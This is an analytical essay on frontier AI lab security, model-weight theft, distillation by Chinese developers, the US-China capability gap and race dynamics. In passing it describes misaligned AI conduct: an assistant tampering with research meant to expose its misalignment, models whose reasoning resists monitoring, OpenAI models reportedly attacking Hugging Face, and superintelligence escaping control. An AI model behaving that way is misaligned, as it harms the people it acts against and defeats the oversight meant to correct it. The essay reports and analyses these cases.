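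They also describe safety measures that should avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives deceptive or unusual inputs, without making it more obedient. AI control has a further advantage if someone steals the weights, because much of the monitoring is not copied with them. Mandatory risk assessments, and measures that reduce racing between companies or countries, could lower the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

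A stolen model that nobody can control would endanger every country, including the thief's, so making a model less useful to thieves is not a good reason to leave it misaligned. But a developer that gets better at alignment will also need better security, because the more reliably a model serves whoever holds its weights, the more useful it is to a thief.

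## What does secrecy cost alignment research?

Security strong enough to stop a state would slow down everyone at an AI company, including the people who work on alignment. A researcher at the safety laboratory Apollo Research, writing in a personal capacity in 2025 about the gap in AI security, thought that many people in the field badly underestimate this slowdown. Strict security might even hinder safety research more than work on making models more capable. The researcher still wanted companies to accept it, and considered the burden small given that they are building something that could do extreme harm.

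### Fewer people and slower experiments

Secrecy harms alignment research most by limiting who can work with the newest models. Each extra person who can experiment on a model is someone a spy could bribe or impersonate, so a secure company keeps the number small. Alignment researchers need access because they have no general theory that predicts how a model will behave without studying it. Most of them try something, such as a new kind of safety training, on the best model available and see how it responds, or look for holes in the system that monitors it. They can do some of this on open-weight models, but an older model may not have the faults that appear in the newest one.

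Waiting for approval also delays research, and it delays short experiments proportionally more. If every experiment needs two days of paperwork, a three-month training run takes about 2 per cent longer, while a one-day test takes three times as long. Safety researchers run many short tests, each of which depends on the result of the last. But capabilities researchers run short tests too, so it isn't clear that approvals slow safety research more.

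Limits on exporting data most hinder interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token of text, storing them at two bytes per number takes 2 MB per token. A full record of the model reading a long magazine article of 5,000 tokens would take 10 GB. If the company let only 10 GB a day leave the servers that hold the weights, one article would use up the day's allowance. The company might not want to release such records anyway, because they can reveal information about the weights.

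Researchers could instead analyze a model inside the enclave that holds its weights and take out only their conclusions. This would be difficult under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, which forbids writing and running code interactively in these enclaves, because interpretability researchers often need to see one result before they can decide what to look at next.

Compartments, which RAND recommends from ISL3 upwards, stop teams from sharing findings. If a new model's written reasoning becomes harder for monitors to follow, a safety researcher needs to know what changed in the model's design or training, the kind of information compartments are meant to hide. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes a real case in which Tomek Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor.

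A secure company must also limit its use of new models as research assistants, since it can't yet trust them with access to the weights. The Apollo researcher expected this limit to become a major disadvantage once models match human researchers. It also partly benefits alignment research, because a misaligned assistant could tamper with the work meant to expose its misalignment.

### Which work slows down more?

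Aschenbrenner thought a 10 per cent slowdown was worth accepting to keep America's secrets. He also believed secrecy could be less of a burden than critics feared, because probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He expected a company that tightens its security gradually to lose less time than one that has to adopt extreme measures all at once.

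Trading firms are a better precedent for capabilities research than for alignment. Traders have little reason to discuss their strategies with outsiders, while safety researchers regularly work with independent evaluators and with counterparts at competing companies. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent was only an illustration, and he made no separate estimate for alignment.

A different reply is that slowing capabilities work helps alignment by leaving more time before models become dangerous. That depends on how much each kind of work slows. Suppose a company is a year away from a dangerous model when it adopts strict security, which cuts capabilities work to a fraction *c* of its old speed and alignment work to a fraction *a*. The dangerous model now arrives after 1/*c* years, and by then the alignment researchers have done *a*/*c* of what they would have done in a year at their old speed.

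If secrecy slows both capabilities and alignment work to 90 per cent of their old speed, alignment researchers get as much done before the model arrives as they would have otherwise. If capabilities work falls to 90 per cent and alignment work to 70, they get only 78 per cent as much done. If the figures are reversed, they get 129 per cent as much done. These figures hold only if the company's own progress determines when the model arrives. If a competitor with looser security will build an equally dangerous model in a year, the alignment researchers have one year at their reduced speed, however much capabilities work has slowed.

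There is little evidence about the real values of *a* and *c*. The Apollo researcher gave reasons but no measurements, and wrote only that the effect on safety research "may" be stronger. Some burdens of security fall mainly on capabilities work, such as the difficulty of training one model across several isolated data centres. But a company rationing access to its best model will be tempted to favour teams that bring in revenue. Separate figures for alignment and capabilities teams from Anthropic's prototype isolated environments would help a great deal.

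The best current reason to expect secrecy to harm alignment research more than capabilities research is that alignment depends on outsiders. A company can make its models more capable on its own, but the public needs outsiders to judge independently whether those models are safe.

### Outside evaluators and hidden models

Outsiders have often never seen the models that most need their scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how companies use leading models internally for months before releasing them. Some may never be released, because a company whose model can speed up its research has good reason not to share it with competitors. Foreign states would most like to steal these internal models, which are also the best placed to pass hidden faults on to their successors, yet the public, policymakers and independent auditors can't see the danger.

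Keeping a model internal also has safety advantages. The company gets time to test it, and an AI Frontiers article suggests giving cyber defenders early access so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers have a public model of similar ability. The article recommends increasing oversight and protection together. Companies would have to tell the US government about their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they secure them, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would start testing earlier in development.

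Telling a government agency is much less risky than publishing, but every outsider with access gives spies another person to target. Intruders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, through a contractor's access. A company that gives evaluators access to its internal models has to secure their accounts and computers as well as its own.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to agree on terms of access for outside evaluators. After its models attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;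 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff between the promise and the pilot: Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

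When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not disclose what each person had done.

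Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

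Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its rules as it went. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

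Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

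All three also deny being the source for a 1 September article in *The Information* about Astra and how hard it is to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor.

The public can't tell which account is right without knowing what the messages contained and what rules applied when the researchers sent them. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted an answer by 13 November and a promise that the company would not fire people for sharing safety information.

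The Astra dispute also complicates Toner's argument that regulators need very little of the information a competitor would want. She is probably right about test results, but whether people can monitor a model's reasoning may depend on how the model is built, which is also one of the company's most valuable secrets. Companies that want to agree not to use certain designs have to tell each other something about their own.

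Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the dismissals could have this effect even if the three were guilty. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell whether their own conversations with outside experts are safe, and the cautious ones will stop having them. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company's security staff tell a leak from an authorised conversation.

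Outsiders rely heavily on such conversations. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Casar and his colleagues, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers said OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals are a reason not to let companies regulate themselves.

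None of this is good evidence that fear of foreign spies has harmed alignment work. OpenAI's public explanation was about trust and company policy, and any company has commercial reasons to keep its designs from American competitors. But guarding against a foreign state would require stricter rules on what staff may tell outsiders, which would make such disputes more likely.

### Publishing alignment methods while guarding capabilities

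*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should keep their capability secrets but publish their alignment methods, including the code, training procedures and tests. This would avoid much of the harm that secrecy does to alignment research.

Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. If it classifies the method, other countries will keep building models without it and will be as likely as before to lose control of one. Publishing the method would make rivals' models safer too, and the United States would still keep whatever makes its own models more capable. On this view, the country gives up almost nothing by publishing, because alignment methods only help prevent loss of control, not win a war or build a better product.

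That last claim is too strong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a counterexample, as the essay concedes, because it made models both better behaved and much more useful. CNAS's case for alignment in the armed forces also rests on the opposite claim, that a country that can rely on its AI will have a military advantage. If CNAS is right, a method that makes models reliable is worth keeping from a rival's army. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a further danger, that people with terrible aims could use the same methods to make a powerful system obey them.

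The essay answers that methods differ in how much they help with alignment and how much they improve capabilities. It argues that governments should publish interpretability tools, monitoring systems, tests and the results of simulated attacks, because these mostly help with alignment. For methods that do both, governments could leave out the details that would improve a rival's capabilities, although other researchers might then be unable to reproduce the work. Where that isn't possible, the essay argues that a small loss of advantage is better than every country working on alignment in secret.

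This seems right for most methods at the alignment end of the spectrum, where a rival gains little and everyone benefits if the rival avoids an accident. Tests need more care, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model may learn to recognise a published test and behave well only while taking it. An evaluator could publish how a test works and keep the questions private.

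Mixed methods are harder, because somebody has to decide which details to remove. A company would be tempted to call too much of its work a capability secret, and an intelligence agency might do the same. The essay therefore proposes that an independent authority, like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judge what counts as alignment. Its experts would have to see a method's secret parts to know what to leave out, so it would need security as good as that of the laboratories it judged.

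## How much of a lead can security protect?

Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of one or two years in which to make superintelligence safe. Estimates from 2026 put the best public Chinese models two to ten months behind the best American ones, so that is roughly how much time security has to protect. The lead might grow if leaks are keeping it short, but it helps alignment only if someone uses the time to be more cautious.

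### Two months or ten?

Most estimates of the lead compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, with open-weight ones. This is roughly a comparison of the United States with China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and some American companies publish weights.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better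 open-weight model, so it depends partly on the date of measurement.

An average over many months avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. On that index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

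Other tests give longer gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. According to Digital Today, that put it roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

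Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. The longer estimates are therefore probably a better guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

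The gap has fluctuated. A chart in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, shows the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind on Epoch's index in September 2023. The gap was three points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and nine points in November 2025. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was five points behind Claude Fable 5.

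Recent forecasts and headlines differ too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A small percentage gap can still mean months of delay. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 8 per cent below the leading Claude model in December.

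All these figures cover public models, but a spy would most want the ones that companies use internally. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its own immediately. If the gap between their public releases were four months, the real gap would be seven.

However, an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company. In Epoch's data for the spring of 2026, a little over three points separated the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the best Chinese model was nearly eight points behind OpenAI's. Keeping Chinese spies out would not give any of the three companies a longer lead over the other two.

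### What each kind of loss gives a rival

Stealing weights closes the gap between models only once. A rival four months behind that steals the leader's best model is level that day, but it then has to make progress of its own. If it improves its models at half the leader's pace, it will be four months behind again after eight months, but if it can match the leader's pace, it will stay level. The stolen model would help it keep up, because the rival could use it to generate unlimited training data without an account that the developer could ban.

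A steady supply of leaked methods instead speeds up the rival's progress, but the effect takes longer to appear. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company that understood a competitor's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the competitor would move further ahead in that time.

Rivals can also work out methods without spying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. If a rival can rediscover a method in seven months, keeping it secret protects at most seven months of lead.

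Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI describes models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but 62.1 per cent on a hard science test where R1 scored 71.5. The smallest version scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 in science. From patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation might reduce the computing needed for broadly similar ability several-fold.

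Kimi K3 may have gained some capabilities from frontier models but not others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found it significantly worse at cyberattack tasks than the newest frontier models, though its overall scores were close to theirs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why its cyberattack results lag behind its overall scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

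None of these losses gives the rival more chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods and distillation together can make up for a tenfold shortage. But distillation lets a company borrow some computing, as Interconnects notes, because the American developer's chips produce the answers. Getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

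### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

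The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. In support, they list the American models each company used and the skills it wanted from them, but they don't show the records behind the list.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, weren't released until August and late September 2025. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies were right that it distilled them but careless about when.

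The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A month earlier, Nathan Lambert had argued in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released to the public only about five weeks before K3. That might be long enough to add examples near the end of training, but K3's main abilities must have come from earlier work.

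Anthropic's counts suggest that the companies differ a great deal in how much they took from Claude. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba in about six weeks of 2026. Anthropic's earlier figures were 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Interconnects considered DeepSeek's total too small to matter, but estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an American open model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage. These counts cover only Claude, so DeepSeek may have taken more from other models.

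Even a large collection of answers mostly helps with an early stage of training. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) explains that developers use distillation to give a model a start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There the model has to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing. Lambert therefore expects distillation to keep losing importance. Both accounts come from people who work on models and use distillation themselves, so they know it well but also have a reason to defend it. The agencies have a good case that distillation was widespread, but a much weaker one that it was the core of Chinese development.

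China rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The accusing agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to disguised accounts and broken terms of service, which the commerce ministry's argument does not address.

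### Why guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation

Rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation even if its weights are perfectly safe, because they can train their own model on the answers the company sends to customers. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which is 16 GB of text at roughly four bytes per token. If outgoing data were limited to 10 GB a day, copying a 1,000 GB weight file would take 100 days, but that text could be sent within two days.

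Developers therefore need other defences. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An innocent customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing it.

Distillers can also switch to a different model. SCSP describes how MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers allegations that the two companies used OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop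 than direct attacks.

Interconnects argues that distillation is almost impossible to prevent fully and that restricting chip sales would do far more. A developer could stop selling direct access to its best model, but it would lose a lot of business. Even complete success might not gain much time. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent laboratories, because China's big technology companies have plenty of their own data.

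### Were the secrets worth 10 to 100 times the computing?

In 2024, *Situational Awareness* expected American laboratories to be years ahead in methods if they could keep their secrets, a much longer lead than the current gap suggests. It assumed that methods improve roughly threefold each year, so a two-year lead would be equivalent to having about 10 times the computing power, and a four-year lead about 100 times.

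On the same trend, a four-month lead in methods is worth a factor of about 1.5, and an eight-month lead about 2.2. The real figures could be lower, because Chinese developers have far less computing power. That might explain their whole delay, in which case their methods would already be as good as the American ones. But Aschenbrenner also thought that a few breakthroughs could matter more than the general trend. He expected developers to run out of useful training text, and believed that China would then be stuck unless it obtained the American solution.

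He had predicted that such breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026, a date that has now passed. He had also predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. They have not pulled far ahead, which could be due to leaks or to rivals rediscovering their methods, as happened with reasoning models. The size of the gap is compatible with both. Better security could have made the lead much longer if leaks have kept it short, but even excellent security would have gained only months if rivals mostly work things out for themselves.

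### If AI takes over AI research

A lead of a few months could become far more valuable once AI systems do most AI research. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that developers' own models were speeding up their research noticeably but not dramatically. It expected this to change within a few years, and thought the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

Suppose a company builds a model that makes its research ten times faster, and its rival is four months away from building one. By the time the rival does, the company will have made 40 months of progress at the old pace, so its four-month lead will have grown to more than three years. If the rival instead steals the model on the first day, it can speed up its own research at once. That one theft could reduce the company's lead by more than all earlier leaks combined.

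Aschenbrenner believed that any American lead would then vanish. He probably overstated this, because automated researchers need chips to run and to do experiments. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. The thief would still advance much faster than before, and the leader would have to assume the worst about its speed.

At this point, weight security would matter most and distillation would matter least, because a company can keep its automated researcher internal and a rival can't distil a model it can't access. The public comparisons would give little warning because they wouldn't include that model. The strongest protections take years to build, so a government that waited until the gap visibly widened would probably start too late.

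## Does a rival's threat justify racing ahead of alignment?

If a few months' lead could decide which country builds superintelligence first, a government has an obvious reason to hurry, even if alignment research can't keep up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's version of the argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Spelled out, it rests on three claims:

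- Whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.
- China is trying to get there first, or will steal its way there.
- A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of misalignment that the United States takes on by hurrying.

Aschenbrenner also claimed that a country comfortably ahead has room to be careful, which appeals to people who worry about misalignment. Under the plan in Situational Awareness, the United States would hurry now to gain a lead of one to two years as a margin for safety, so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. That lead would allow time for his six extra months of alignment research, for turning AI systems to defence if someone invented a new weapon of mass destruction, and for politicians to think.

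America's actual lead is much shorter. If the best Chinese models are two to ten months behind, an American developer that stopped for six months might end up level with its rival or behind it. Aschenbrenner also wrote that a lead of only months on superintelligence could be decisive in war. A president who believed that would find it very hard to give up six months of that lead.

### If being first decides everything

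In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race and reason that superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence to give one country a decisive military advantage. It would also have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, or see it coming and interfere.

Both conditions make misalignment more dangerous. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if it escaped control. A sudden jump in ability would leave researchers very little time to check whether methods that controlled weaker models still worked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could provide a decisive advantage should, for the same reasons, be more afraid of losing control of it.

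It isn't clear that superintelligence would bring such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could locate a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat even plans drawn up by a superintelligence. In actual wars, better technology has often mattered less than people expected. The United States had a large technical advantage in Afghanistan and still withdrew, because it was never willing to do what total victory required. If the military gains from AI are gradual, being a few months behind would hurt business but wouldn't justify accepting a less trustworthy model.

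Racing can still be rational for a government that expects a decisive advantage, as Katzke and Futerman show. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China can control the system. A government that puts its own survival first will therefore go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement, since each government would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

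### A lead worth attacking

A well-guarded lead could bring dangers of its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up with an American superintelligence project by spying on it, but that if security prevents this, China may decide to attack the project before it succeeds. The strictest security could make an attack easier, because it would concentrate the work in a few places.

They see three ways to avoid this danger. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it still expected to win. That requires a close race, in which Aschenbrenner's safety margin would not exist.

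This conclusion may be too pessimistic. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing, especially while many politicians dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more likely once a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. But that is when Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to slow down and use its lead.

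In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to dominance, by hacking it or, if necessary, striking its data centres. If every government knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying for dominance. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

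Deterrence through the threat of sabotage works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing and has some way to stop it. Security that shut out every foreign spy and saboteur would weaken the deterrent. A country could still guard its weights closely while letting rivals see how far its AI had advanced, but many of the measures that prevent theft also prevent sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined state's project.

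### What does China want?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the most detailed case that China isn't racing. The article is based on research its author did with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. China's fullest national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need.

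The heads of several Chinese companies do talk about AGI, though they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals. According to Transformer, Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

People who think China is racing can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). When an open statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's plan and argued that a pause by America alone would give China an enormous advantage.

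Other advocates of an American lead argue mostly from what China could do. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* urges democracies not to make it easier for the Party to close the gap. This advice could be sound even if Beijing has no plan to build superintelligence.

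Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which seems right on the public evidence. China's published plans don't rule out a secret programme, but one as large as the American companies' would be hard to hide. Even Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he counted on that to give the laboratories time to improve their security.

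A government unwilling to spend hundreds of billions of dollars building a superintelligence might still be willing to steal one. Evidence that China isn't racing therefore weakens the case for the US to build quickly much more than the case for protecting American models from theft.

If China keeps up by copying, that also weakens the case that America must race to stay ahead. A rival that depends on copying slows down when the leader does, because it has to wait for a better model to distil or a new method to steal. If the US security agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would shrink the lead only a little. If Chinese developers mostly work things out for themselves, a slowdown would shrink it more, but security would also do less to protect it. The main exception is a stolen model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief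 could then make progress without copying.

### Who benefits from the race story?

Some critics think that talk of a race does harm whatever China intends. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, points out that Beijing also hears what American companies tell Washington. If executives say that the country in second place will be at the winner's mercy, China has a reason to speed up, or to stop the Americans by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of the danger makes that danger more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

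Many of those who warn about a race with China also benefit from the warning. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that campaigned against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

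The claim may be true even though it is convenient for the people who make it, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI, so Transformer has interests too. The SB 1047 campaign is the strongest of these examples, because the bill's opponents used China as an argument against making model testing mandatory. But they warned about Chinese progress rather than Chinese spies, so the campaign is evidence of harm from racing, not from security against theft.

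The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI began to narrow to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022. American policy then focused on staying ahead of China and slowing it with export controls.

Werner considers model weights the most important thing to protect if America wants to keep its advantage. But she doubts that even government help could make them completely safe, and sees that as a possible reason for the United States to cooperate with China. Harris and Harris started from much the same doubt but concluded that America should lock down its laboratories.

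### Could both sides hold back?

Two governments can agree to hold back only if each would keep its word as long as the other did. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

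But the result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2, which is barely better than what each side gets if both race. If the lone racer got 9, the government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it got 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about cooperation with China often disagree about how much a lone racer would gain.

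Roussel and colleagues built a model in which the value of winning can vary. A leading state and a trailing one each decide whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with losing, but race if they fear losing more, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases, both would pause if they trusted each other, while in others the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on expert surveys, so the model can show which beliefs lead to a pause but not whether those beliefs are correct.

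The model doesn't include theft, which could either strengthen or weaken the temptation to race. A theft would bring the rival level, and both states are most tempted to race when they are level. But if everyone expects theft, winning is worth less, and a pause becomes easier to accept. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Better security would reduce the temptation to race by keeping the states further apart, but increase it by making winning more valuable.

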